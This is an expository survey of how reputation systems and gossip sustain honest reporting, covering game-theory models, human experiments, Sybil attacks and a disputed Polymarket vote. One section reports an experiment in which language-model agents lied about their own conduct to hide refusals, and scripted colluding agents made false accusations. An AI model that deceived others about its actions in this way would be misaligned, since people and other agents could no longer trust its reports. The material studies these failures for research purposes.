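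If the discount factor between her orders is above 0.84, there is an equilibrium in which the shop always tries to deliver on time and refunds her when it fails. But in other equilibria, the shop sometimes saves money by delivering late, and she reports that all is well. She gains 1 from a prompt delivery, loses 1 from a late one, and could gain 0.8 from the restaurant instead. She therefore puts up with late deliveries as long as they make up no more than 10% of her orders, so up to 10% of the reports can be false. If the restaurant charged 1.1, the limit would be 5%.

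A reputation for complaining can lower this limit. Suppose the shop thinks some clients always report honestly, even when it is against their interest. An ordinary client can imitate them by complaining every time, until the shop stops testing her. The figures below assume a discount factor of 0.95 and that the shop loses 2.5 from each complaint.

| Share of clients the shop thinks always report honestly | Late deliveries before it gives up |
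|---|---|
| 20% | At most 3 |
| 40% | At most 1 |

If 20% of clients are stubborn complainers, a client loses so much while building the reputation that the limit on false reports stays at 10%. Above 40%, one complaint is enough to build it, and the limit falls to about 0.05% by Jurca and Faltings's formula, although their text gives 0.5%. A large minority of stubborn complainers can therefore keep the whole record accurate, but a few do little for everyone else. Clients who deal with a shop only once can't build such a reputation.

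### When the listener would rather forgive

Most of these arguments rely on a threat to stop listening to an agent that lied. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, point out that carrying out the threat hurts the listener too, so the listener and the liar may agree to start again.

In one example, a salesperson wants to sell every product, but two thirds of the products are of low quality. She gets 1 for each sale, and the customer gets 1 for each correct decision, which means buying a good product or refusing a bad one. If she is honest and he believes her, he gets 1 per round and she gets 1/3 on average. If he stops listening, he never buys, so he averages 2/3 and she gets nothing. After a lie, both would therefore prefer to return to honest advice. If she expects this, his threat to stop listening doesn't deter her from lying.

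Kivinen and Kuzmics require an equilibrium to be weakly renegotiation-proof, meaning that the players never both prefer how they would play at some other point in the same equilibrium. Any punishment that hurts the salesperson must therefore leave the customer at least as well off as usual.

This rules out the customer's ideal outcome. To get a payoff of 1 even while he punishes her, he would have to keep believing honest reports, and she could then sell everything by lying. As a milder punishment, he could refuse half of the products she calls good. He would then get 5/6 if she is honest, but she could still sell half of her products by lying. She will therefore be honest in normal times only if honesty lets her sell at least half of her products then.

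He can arrange this by buying some of the products she truthfully tells him are bad. In the efficient equilibria that survive renegotiation, he buys between a quarter and a half of them and gets between 2/3 and 5/6. Honest advice is still possible, but he has to give up some of the benefit to get it.

The theorem covers one adviser and one listener. An adviser who has lied to a large group may find it harder to renegotiate with all its members, but any member who values the advice has the same reason as a single listener to start listening again. Kivinen and Kuzmics also assume that players see each other's full strategies after each round, though they argue that the results would essentially hold if players saw only the facts, the message and the action.

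### Records that the agent can erase

A reputation for honesty also depends on a record that the agent can't edit. Online sellers can bribe customers or threaten to sue them to get bad reviews deleted. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) studies a firm that can erase any entry in its record for less than it would cost to supply high quality. The firm is either honest, meaning it always supplies high quality and never erases anything, or opportunistic. Customers see the remaining entries, but not the firm's age or how many entries it has erased.

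Since opportunistic firms can erase bad entries, a firm can prove its honesty only by having a long record. This puts new firms under suspicion. Suppose 90% of firms are honest and 1% leave the market each round, with new ones taking their place. At any time, only 1% of honest firms are new and have an empty record. If opportunistic firms always supplied low quality and erased it, all of their records would be empty. To a customer, a firm with an empty record would then have only an 8% chance of being honest. If firms lived ten times as long, that chance would fall below 1%, because even fewer honest firms would be new.

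In equilibrium, an opportunistic firm supplies high quality for a while, and customers trust it more as its record grows. But for a firm with a long expected life, trust grows so slowly that the cost of earning it uses up nearly all of the benefit. Pei proves that such a firm's average payoff per round is at most (1−δ)c/δ in every equilibrium, where c is the cost of erasing an entry. If c is 0.1 and δ is 0.99, this bound is about 0.001, compared with a payoff of 1 for a firm that everyone knows to be honest. The result holds even if only a small fraction of firms are opportunistic.

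Showing customers less of the record doesn't necessarily help. A platform might display at most ten entries so that new firms could catch up quickly. Pei finds that no such policy raises an opportunistic firm's payoff above what it would get if customers had no information. Without information, customers trust a firm only if they already think enough firms are honest.

The problem is that nobody can see the deletions. If the platform showed how many entries each firm had erased, a deletion would be as damaging as a bad review, since honest firms never erase anything. A firm could then escape its record only by starting again under a new name.

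## Do populations actually settle on honest reporting?

An honest equilibrium is of little use to a group that never reaches it or later drifts away from it. Theorists use evolutionary models to study whether groups reach it and stay there. In these models, each agent follows a fixed rule instead of working out its best reply. Successful rules spread through imitation, and occasionally an agent tries a new rule at random. Honest reporting lasts only if agents that try something else earn less.

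Honesty can spread from a small minority if liars are punished. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulate 3,000 agents of three different strengths, loosely inspired by wasps whose facial markings indicate how aggressive they are. Agents signal their strength before a possible fight, and 85% of them signal falsely at the start. A fight reveals their true strength, and the winner takes more from a loser that lied. For instance, an agent of medium strength takes half of an honest loser's resources and three quarters of a dishonest one's. Agents that run low on resources are replaced by new ones, which copy the signals of a more successful agent. Deception dies out under severe punishment, but some of it persists when punishment is somewhat milder.

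In this model, punishing a liar benefits the punisher, so agents don't need to care about the group to do it. But the agents are signalling their own strength, which the fight then tests, and there is no comparable test for gossip about what someone else did in private.

### How truthful gossip can drift away

Odouard and Price (2022) point out in *Tit for Tattling* that most models of reputation assume gossip is truthful. In their basic model, agents play a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round, then tag each other 0 or 1 for the next partner to see. They follow a norm called stern judging, which means they cooperate with partners tagged 1, defect against partners tagged 0, and give a 1 to anyone who followed the same rule. Stern judging is the milder rule that closed the gaps in the proof for the donation game.

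An agent's next partner looks at the tag the agent received, so the tags it gives affect only other agents. An agent that follows the norm in its actions but hands out tags at random therefore earns as much as an honest one, and nothing drives it out. In a population of N agents, a new rule that earns as much as the old one has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over by luck, or 2% with 50 agents. If careless or dishonest reporters keep appearing, one kind will probably take over eventually.

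The damage may go unnoticed for a long time. In the donation game with c = 1, b = 5 and δ = 0.9, suppose that a share h of recipients report honestly and the rest report good or bad at random with equal probability. Refusing to give then raises a donor's chance of a bad report by h, so giving is worthwhile if hδb ≥ c, that is, if at least 22% of recipients are honest. As honesty declines, donors still have reason to give until it falls below that threshold, but a growing share of those who give lose their good standing undeservedly, reaching 39% at the threshold.

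Agents who receive gossip may stop relying on it even earlier. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent that of others. The players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable, which is how a population reaches the babbling equilibrium.

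To discourage lying, Odouard and Price let third parties watch an interaction and report whether the partners told the truth about it. A liar then gets a bad tag, as a cheater does, and loses future cooperation. Failing to report counts as lying. The norm must also reward the conduct it requires, as stern judging does.

Their last condition is that agents sometimes make mistakes. If nobody ever defects, an agent that praises everyone sends exactly the same messages as an honest one. Such agents can multiply unnoticed, leaving the population defenceless when a real cheater arrives. Occasional accidental defections reveal which agents report them.

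When all three conditions hold, honest reporting is strictly better than lying, so it is no longer vulnerable to drift. But this remedy needs a third agent that sees both what happened and what the partners reported, and there is no such agent when Ann cheats Bob in private.

### When everyone keeps their own opinion

Reputation systems can also fail when nobody lies. Earlier theorists had found eight norms, known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable if everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this assumption to having a central authority assign reputations that the whole population adopts. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped the assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In their main simulations, agents see 90% of other agents' interactions,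 misread 5% of what they see, and form their own opinions.

Stern judging does especially badly. Suppose Ivan misreads what Jana did and decides she is bad. When he next meets her, he refuses to help, as the norm requires. The others think Jana is good, so they consider Ivan bad and will approve of anyone who refuses to help him. Ivan still thinks he is good, so he will disapprove of anyone who does.

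Disagreement spreads quickly, as a short calculation shows. Two observers of the same action see it differently 9.5% of the time. Under stern judging, they also disagree about a donor if they already disagreed about the recipient, unless a misreading cancels this out. If they start in full agreement, they disagree about 9.5% of agents after everyone has been a donor once, 33% after five times and 44% after ten. The limit is 50%, the level expected if their opinions were random. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, stern judges also end up assigning reputations at random.

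They then let followers of each norm compete with agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect, in a population of 50 where the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up. Agents follow four of the eight norms, including stern judging, less than 1% of the time. Under these four, a defector earns a good reputation by refusing to help an agent with a bad one, so defectors who mostly meet each other look good. Agents follow two other norms 24% and 30% of the time. They follow a seventh norm half of the time, but by then its followers think everyone is bad and never cooperate.

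Only one norm, consistent standing, prevails, at 89%. It resembles stern judging, except that when two bad agents meet, the donor has to help to regain good standing. Even where this norm is common, cooperation rarely exceeds 65%.

The milder rule for the donation game therefore depends on the reports being public. After a false public report, the group still agrees on who is good. If each agent relies on its own observations instead, each mistake spreads to the reputation of whoever deals with the misjudged agent next. Public gossip is useful even when agents could observe most interactions themselves, because it keeps their opinions aligned.

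Later work is less pessimistic about private opinions. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) argue that *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* also replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with a continuous scale, and finds that missing some interactions mainly affects how the population approaches its final state. With a scale, a single misreading can shift an opinion slightly instead of reversing it. But these models deal with honest errors, and a scale does not by itself give anyone a reason to report truthfully.

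### Gossip experiments with people

People don't start from random rules, and many dislike lying. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) tested whether people pass on useful reports when they have nothing to gain by it. The 216 participants, in nine sessions of 24, played in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. Each point contributed returned only half a point to the contributor, so keeping everything always earned more in the short run.

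Everyone played three versions of the game, with six rounds each, and never met the same person twice within a version. In the basic version, they saw only what their current partners contributed. In the second, they could also send a note about one of those partners to the people that partner would meet next. In the third, the people who received the notes could vote before the round to exclude one member, and two votes were enough. An excluded participant earned nothing that round.

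| | Average contribution out of 60 | Trend over six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 17.5 | Falling |
| Gossip | 29.8 | Falling |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | Rising |

Participants were excluded in 15% of cases, and the third figure counts them as contributing nothing. Exclusion is a strong threat here. If everyone else contributes fully, a participant who keeps all 10 points gains 5, but loses 20 if the next group excludes him. Free riding is then worthwhile only if the chance of exclusion is below 25%. Excluded participants raised their contributions by 2.9 points when they returned, compared with 0.3 for the others over the same rounds.

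Gossip without exclusion raised contributions, but they still declined from round to round. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a warning about a selfish partner also makes people afraid of being exploited, so they contribute less. In a group of four with a common fund, contributing less hurts the innocent members too, as collective punishment did in the donation game.

Participants used 85% of their opportunities to send a note in the gossip game and 82% in the game with exclusion. The less someone contributed relative to the group, the more notes others wrote about them and the more negative those notes were. The highest contributor in a group was never excluded, so any attempts to smear that player into exclusion failed.

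Like recipients in the donation game, the writers had nothing to gain or lose from what they wrote, and most seem to have told the truth. Feinberg and colleagues coded the notes as positive, negative or neutral but did not count how many were false, so the evidence for honesty is the link between notes and conduct. That link was clear but loose, and in the round where it was weakest, relative contributions explained only a little over 12% of the variation in reputations.

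The experiment supports the idea that a slight preference for honesty breaks the tie in people, but it doesn't show how large a bribe would overcome that preference.

### Gossip among language models

Zhu and colleagues also ran their donation game, whose equilibrium leaves recipients indifferent about what they report, as an experiment with language models. Nine agents, all copies of the same model, played 36 rounds with c = 1, b = 5 and δ = 0.99. Each round was one meeting between two agents, and 36 is the number of possible pairs among nine, so each agent was a donor only four times. The researchers ran each condition five times, which gives 180 decisions per condition to give or refuse.

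The prompts described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and contained no instruction to cooperate or be honest. After each meeting, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a message of up to 150 words for everyone to read. In a further test, donors could also report on their own conduct. The first three columns of the table show how often donors gave, and the last shows how often their reports about themselves were true.

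| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip and self-reports | True self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 22% | 49% |
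| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models. In a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, reviews had a similar effect on some of the models. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o Mini, it rose only from 0% to 13%, and the agents were no better off overall.

Runs differed widely from their averages. For Gemini and Qwen, the standard errors are 22 and 24 percentage points, about as large as five runs with these averages can produce. Standard errors this large occur when agents give almost always in some runs and almost never in others. Groups of identical agents in the same game apparently ended up in different equilibria, as the theory allows.

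### Do the agents respond to incentives?

In theory, giving is worthwhile in this game if δ is at least c/b, or 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner behaved accordingly, never giving at δ = 0.1, giving 80% of the time at 0.5 and always giving at 0.99. At the same three values, o4-mini gave 1%, 97% and 98% of the time. GPT-4o Mini gave every time even at 0.1, where it would have earned more by keeping its money.

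Zhu and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the agents that the game would end after 36 rounds. The version described as endless also stopped after 36 rounds, so the two differed only in what the agents were told. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner went from always giving to never giving, and o4-mini went from giving 98% of the time to 2%. GPT-4o Mini still gave 96% of the time.

These results complicate an earlier finding by Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models tend to free-ride in public goods games. Zhu and colleagues' explanation, that reasoning models cooperate only when it benefits them, fits DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini well. It fits Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they also class as a reasoning model, less well, because that model gave 52% of the time at δ = 0.1 and only 73% at δ = 0.99.

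If the explanation is right, agents give because they benefit from it, and they may also lie when that benefits them. This game didn't test this, because recipients had nothing to gain from a false report.

Small changes to the set-up also had large effects on the weaker models. Agents normally wrote reflections after each meeting and could consult them later. Without this step, Qwen and Kimi never gave, while Gemini's cooperation rose from 60% to 98%. In a related game with five agents, where both partners choose whether to give, Llama cooperated 17% of the time, compared with 94% in the donation game. Any of these rates may therefore reflect the set-up as well as the model.

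### Where the messages get their meaning

In another test, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1. o4-mini gave 99% of the time when the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, but 20% of the time when it didn't. One o4-mini donor reasoned that a good signal would be worth nothing to it because nobody had agreed on what the signals meant, so it kept its money. Without the explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still gave 82% of the time, but most of the other models gave much less often.

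This is the babbling equilibrium. Messages in ordinary language avoided much of the problem, probably because the models had already learned from human text what praise and criticism mean and how people react to them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation may partly depend on this. Unlike agents in the evolutionary models, these agents start with a shared language and some idea of how gossip works, so the experiment doesn't show them inventing honest communication from scratch. That prior knowledge may be a large part of why four decisions each were enough.

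According to Zhu and colleagues, a reputation system by Ren and colleagues (2025) included altruistic agents from the beginning, so it leaves open whether purely self-interested agents would reach the same outcome on their own.

### False reports in the experiments

Recipients sometimes misreported without any apparent motive. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating just after the donor had refused to give, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor who had given, advising everyone to shun him. Zhu and colleagues give examples but no overall rate of false gossip. After a defection in the five-agent game, only 42.6% of reasoning models' messages and 38.2% of chat models' messages had a negative tone, though a neutral message can still state the facts.

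Donors had a clearer motive to lie about themselves, and their self-reports are where honest reporting failed. Several models have high rates of true self-reports in the table mainly because their donors usually gave and so had nothing to hide. Assuming donors lied only to hide refusals, they hid about 70% of them across all eight models. Llama's donors gave 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, which suggests that they lied about nearly every refusal. Even Gemini's donors, whose reports were 90% true, hid about a third of their refusals.

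Qwen's donors never gave. One donor explained that nobody had a track record in the first round, so others would not know whom to believe when its report contradicted the recipient's. It decided to keep the money and claim to have given it.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models when donors can misreport, which is true compared with no gossip at all. But compared with gossip from recipients alone, cooperation fell sharply for Llama, Kimi and Qwen, and by 21 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat. Letting the accused answer did not help these groups, because agents can deny an accusation without penalty and readers can't check the denial.

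They also call the lies short-sighted, because the models that lied most earned least. Llama's agents earned 2.2 on average and Qwen's earned nothing, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's earned 15.4. But every group contained copies of only one model, so these averages compare a group of liars with a group of honest agents. A test of equilibrium would put a single liar among honest agents, for example one Llama agent among eight copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner.

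A test with two colluding agents comes closer. The two always refused to give, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues explain that capable agents compared the gossip with their own experience, discounted the false accusations and gave less to the two who kept refusing. However, the colluders followed a fixed script. They never gave, so unlike the enemy in Sobel's model, they did not build up credibility first.

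### From nine agents to a large network

Agents can check gossip against their own experience much more easily in a group of nine than in a large network. By the end of the game, each of the nine has dealt with all the others and has first-hand evidence about them. In a network of 400, an agent that has dealt with eight partners has such evidence about only 2% of the others, so it has to take nearly every report on trust or judge it by who else agrees.

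The agents also read the complete record of gossip before each decision. With nine agents, the record holds at most 36 messages. In a network of 400 with 200 meetings a round, it would hold 20,000 messages and up to three million words after 100 rounds. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. That would keep prompts short, but an agent would miss signs that a particular author makes false accusations, because those signs are in messages about other agents.

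The experiment also doesn't select among agents. The evolutionary models cover many generations, over which rules that do slightly better or equally well can spread. Four decisions per agent are far too few for such changes, so even perfect cooperation in all five runs doesn't show that honest gossip would last. A deployed network could change this way if its owners kept the agents that earned the most and replaced the rest.

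Seven of the eight models date from 2025 and GPT-4o Mini from 2024, and more capable models have since replaced them. Newer models may well follow incentives more closely, as the better reasoners did here. If so, predicting their behaviour will depend less on the exact rates in the table and more on who gains from a false report.

Small games are still useful for finding out how honest reporting can fail. A single run in which agents stop trusting one another shows that a set-up can break down. To estimate how often this would happen in a real network, researchers would need to include a mix of models, recipients who sometimes misread what donors did, and witnesses who can gain by lying.

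## What changes when one party can misreport at scale?

Most of the proofs so far are about whether a single agent with a single name could gain by lying while all the others are honest. Online, one party can abandon its name for a new one or act under many names at once. Fortune (2024) reported that one trader made about $40 million betting on the 2024 US presidential election on Polymarket under four usernames. Anyone watching the bets would have seen four large traders who agreed. AI agents make this easier, because a program behind each name can trade and write like a separate participant.

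### Starting again under a new name

In the market of 400, with G = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, a cheater loses 99 if everyone shuns it. But if it can return in the next round under a new name, and the others trust newcomers, it loses nothing. It can then cheat in every round and earn 1.5 instead of 1. Honest reports don't deter it, because they concern a name it no longer uses.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyse this problem and several remedies. The simplest is an entry fee. A cheater gains G now and pays the fee F in the next round, so cheating doesn't pay if δF ≥ G, that is, if

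F ≥ G/δ.

Here the fee must be at least 0.505, however many agents there are. An honest agent pays it once, out of a total expected payoff of 100.

The fee must be larger to deter lies, because a group catches only some of them. In the donation game, the punishment for a false report had to exceed 10 if the group checked one report in ten. If liars can pay to return in the next round, the fee must be at least 10/0.9, or about 11.1, at δ = 0.9. That is about 60% of the 18.4 that an honest newcomer starting as a donor expects to earn in total.

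Fees also affect rich and poor differently. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average and earn 1 per round if everyone cooperates. A player gains 1 by cheating, and a rich player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor player does. A fee must be at least 111 to deter the rich player, but the poor one won't pay more than 10 to enter. The online forum MetaFilter has charged new members $5, which may be enough to discourage a troll but not a company with millions at stake.

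Treating newcomers badly can also remove the gain from cheating and returning under a new name. In Friedman and Resnick's main model, G and L are both 1, and newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. If 10% of players leave after each round and the group is large, established players must defect in 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer then averages −0.05 in its first round, while an established player averages 1.06. A cheater that returns under a new name loses the difference of 1.11 if it is still in the game, or 1 on average, which equals its gain from cheating.

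These dues are wasteful because a defection lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 and raises the established player's by only 1. The average payoff falls from 1 to 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. Mistreating newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected would help little, because if each of 400 players accidentally defects in 1% of rounds, only 2% of rounds pass without a defection.

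This loss arises even though Friedman and Resnick assume that everyone can see an accurate record of what each name has done. Names that are easy to replace also make it harder to keep that record accurate, because a reporter that can change its name has little to lose from being caught in a lie.

### Many names at once

An entry fee that deters one cheat may not stop a party from buying many names and keeping them all. Suppose the market of 400 settles disputes by a majority vote of its members. At 0.505 each, 401 extra names cost about 203 and form a majority. Their owner can threaten to have honest sellers expelled. Each would lose 99 if expelled, so if the owner demands 1 from each of the 400, it collects 400, about twice what it spent. Sugaya and Wolitzky's assumption that bad types gain nothing by ruining others doesn't hold here.

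Sybil identities are names that look independent but belong to one party. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argues that a large network cannot realistically keep them out unless some authority certifies identities. Without such an authority, two parties can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For instance, the network can ask every applicant to solve a difficult computing puzzle within the same minute.

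If a network gives a name to anyone who solves a puzzle, a party with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 100 puzzles and obtain 100 names. Making the puzzles harder would exclude the weakest members. The network must also test everyone at the same time, because otherwise even a weak computer can pass the test under one name after another, without limit.

Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 400 honest members test applicants at different times, and the network accepts any name that 20 of them vouch for. An attacker can present a different name to each group of 20 and pass their tests one after another. It then has 20 accepted names, enough to vouch for as many more as it likes.

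Peer-to-peer networks are still vulnerable because they have no trusted authority and no control over who joins, according to *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025).

If a group can at least keep the attacker's share of names low, it can choose witnesses or judges at random. The table shows how often the attacker would control a majority of them.

| Attacker's share of all names | With 5 judges | With 101 judges |
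|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Almost never |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% |

Adding judges makes the verdict more reliable while the attacker holds less than half of the names, and less reliable once it holds more. Random selection works only for questions that any member can judge, such as whether a photograph shows a broken camera. If only Ann and Bob were present when Ann cheated, a hundred randomly chosen judges would know nothing about it.

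### Which reputation rules can resist invented raters?

Many networks combine members' ratings of one another into a score for each member. A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on whose they are. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them, is an example. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved an impossibility result for symmetric rules, as *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes.

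No symmetric rule can always prevent an attacker from improving its rank if the attacker can invent as many names as it likes. Suppose Max has a lower score than Nina in a network of 400. He creates 400 names that rate one another exactly as the real members do. One of them is a copy of Nina, and a symmetric rule must give it the same score as the real Nina because the pattern of ratings around both is identical. Max now controls one of the best-rated names in the network. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker can add only one name.

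To resist such copies, a rule needs a starting point that the attacker can't duplicate, such as the member who is asking. A method called max-flow treats ratings like pipes of different widths. Suppose Lena gives Omar a trust rating of 10, Omar gives Max 3, and nobody else rates Max. Max's score for Lena is the most that can flow from her to him, which is 3. If he invents 100 names and has them praise one another, none can score above 3, because any flow to them must pass through Omar's rating of Max.

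But each of Max's 100 names can score 3. If Lena lends every member an amount equal to its score, Max can borrow 300 instead of 3. Stannat and colleagues therefore argue that a rule should limit the total gain across all of an attacker's names relative to what the attacker has contributed, which max-flow does not do.

Lena could make the names share a single borrowing limit of 3. But if 100 honest people all join through Max, they look just like 100 invented names, and Lena will lend each of them only 0.03. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines a similar trade-off among resisting Sybil identities, doing without a trusted authority, and having a rule that applies widely.

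Max can also improve his rank by lowering someone else's score. Suppose Lena rates Max at 5 and Nina at 1, and Max rates Nina at 5. Nina then scores 6 and Max scores 5, but if Max withdraws his rating, Nina's score drops to 1. Loiseau therefore lists max-flow as failing to protect ranks, while Stannat and colleagues write that it does. They may disagree because they make different assumptions about whether an attacker can withdraw ratings as well as invent names.

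A rule called PathRank avoids this by using only the single best chain of trust to each member. Each additional link weakens a chain, so Max can't be on the best chain to someone who ranks above him, and withdrawing his rating wouldn't hurt that person. But the rule ignores how many people trust someone, so fifty separate recommendations count for no more than the best one.

The average star rating on a shopping site has no such protection, because every rating counts equally. If a seller has 40 honest ratings averaging 3.5 stars, 80 fake five-star ratings raise the average to 4.5. If the 40 honest ratings average 4.5 instead, a competitor needs only 16 fake one-star ratings to lower the average to 3.5.

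The site can restrict ratings to people who bought something. If a product costs $20 and the site takes a 10% commission, the first seller can buy its own product 80 times and lose only the $160 in commission. The competitor has to spend $320 on 16 purchases, although it can resell the goods. The requirement therefore protects better against false accusations than against self-praise. It also prevents people from reporting a seller who refused to deal with them.

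Many reputation systems rely on secret algorithms, outside information about malicious users, or low stakes, according to Christiano's *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016). Secrecy is a weak defence against someone with thousands of accounts, who can use some of them to find out which ratings the system counts. Christiano proposes a system with a mathematical guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions.

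### Five copies are not five witnesses

Reporters can also make the same mistake without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose each of five reporters is right 80% of the time about whether a seller cheated. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they are identical copies that see the same evidence, they all give the same answer, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

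Most real cases lie in between. In the middle column below, the reporters share one judgement in half of cases and judge independently in the rest.

| Number of reporters | Independent | Half shared | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 90% | 80% |

If reporters are each right 80% of the time and share half of their judgements, even a million of them can't do better than 90%, which is about what three independent ones achieve. AI agents built on one language model have the same training, so they share many blind spots. Their answers may be worded differently because words are chosen partly at random, but this doesn't remove a shared error. A group can do better by using different models, even if each is weaker. Three independent reporters who are each right 75% of the time give a correct majority 84% of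 the time, which beats any number of identical reporters at 80%.

Mistaking copies for independent reporters is most dangerous when they agree. Suppose one seller in ten cheats, and all five reporters accuse the same seller. The chance that he cheated is 99% if the reporters are independent, but 31% if they are copies, the same as after a single accusation.

Copies also undermine the idea of equilibrium, which covers only one deviator at a time. If Ben-Porath and Kahneman's two witnesses are copies with the same instructions, whatever leads one to lie will probably lead the other to lie too. Their reports then match, and the group punishes neither. The same is true if a developer's update changes how all the copies report.

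Outsiders can also exploit this. If a seller finds wording that makes one copy give it a good rating, the same wording will probably work on all of them. As with honest errors, if the trick has a 20% chance of working on any given model, it fools a majority of five independent models 6% of the time, but a majority of five copies 20% of the time.

Peer prediction has a similar weakness. Copies that learn from the same rewards may appear to collude without any communication or agreement, because they may all arrive at the same shallow rule, such as rating plumbers by their initials.

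One advantage of shared judgement is that copies of a model reading the same evidence would be less prone to the disagreements that undermined cooperation in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. A group could use one model to keep the record consistent, as long as it doesn't also count the model's copies as separate witnesses.

### A vote on a disputed bet

One way to make extra accounts useless is to allocate votes by money held instead of by account. When Polymarket users disagree about how to settle a bet, the platform relies on UMA, a system whose users hold digital tokens. Anyone can propose an outcome, and others then have two hours to challenge it by posting a bond, according to Fortune. If there is a dispute, token holders vote in proportion to their holdings, so an owner who divides tokens among a thousand accounts gains no votes.

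In March 2025, this system settled a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that bettors had staked about $7 million and that the probability of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. The market paid out on "yes", and many users suspected that a large token holder had manipulated the vote.

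ForkLog (2025), citing the journalist Colin Wu, reported that one holder cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of all votes, through three accounts. The figure comes from a social media post and is hard to reconcile with blockchain data in which a prominent "yes" voter accounted for only about 1.3 million tokens. UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*).

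Even if the 25% figure is right, it doesn't show that one holder decided the result. If a simple majority was enough, at least a third of the other votes must also have been "yes". Those voters may have believed that "yes" was correct, followed the large holder, or been the large holder under other names. The public record of accounts doesn't show which explanation is true.

The case shows how weak the financial deterrent can be. CoinDesk puts the bond for proposing an outcome at $750. At a probability of 9%, a share that pays $1 if the answer is "yes" costs about 9 cents, so $9,000 buys 100,000 shares if the price doesn't move. A false "yes" would then earn the buyer a profit of $91,000, over 100 times the bond. A bond that grew with the size of the market would deter false reports better, but it would also prevent people with little money from challenging a false result.

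Voting by tokens prevents a party from gaining votes by inventing names, but a few wealthy holders can then control the verdict. It works well only if the largest holders lose more from a false verdict, for instance because the tokens fall in value, than they can gain by betting on it.

### Which AI agents meet the conditions?

The honest equilibria in earlier sections generally need reporters with lasting identities, a concern for future payoffs, independent observations and separate owners. AI agents don't automatically have any of these.

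It is easy to give an agent a lasting name, but an operator can replace the model behind that name overnight and keep the good ratings that the old model earned. Friedman and Resnick mention an economic model by Tadelis in which able sellers pass on their names to less able ones, so a good name is weaker evidence of its current owner's ability. Ratings of AI agents become less informative in the same way unless the record shows when the underlying model changed.

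An agent's operator may care about the future even if the agent does not. An agent that stops running after one task has no next round, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments the better reasoners stopped giving when they knew the game would end. But the operator may stay in business for years. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents, each with future payoffs worth 99. If the group expels only the agent that lied, the operator loses at most 99. If the group expels all 1,000, the operator loses 99,000, so it has good reason to supervise what its agents report.

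Under this kind of collective responsibility, a single honest mistake could exclude 1,000 useful agents, and the rest of the group would lose them as trading partners. Like the customer in Kivinen and Kuzmics's model, the group might prefer to forgive. A suspension or a fine in proportion to the harm would be a more credible threat.

Independent observation requires different sources as well as different models. Ten agents that check a seller's reliability on the same website share one source, even if different developers built them.

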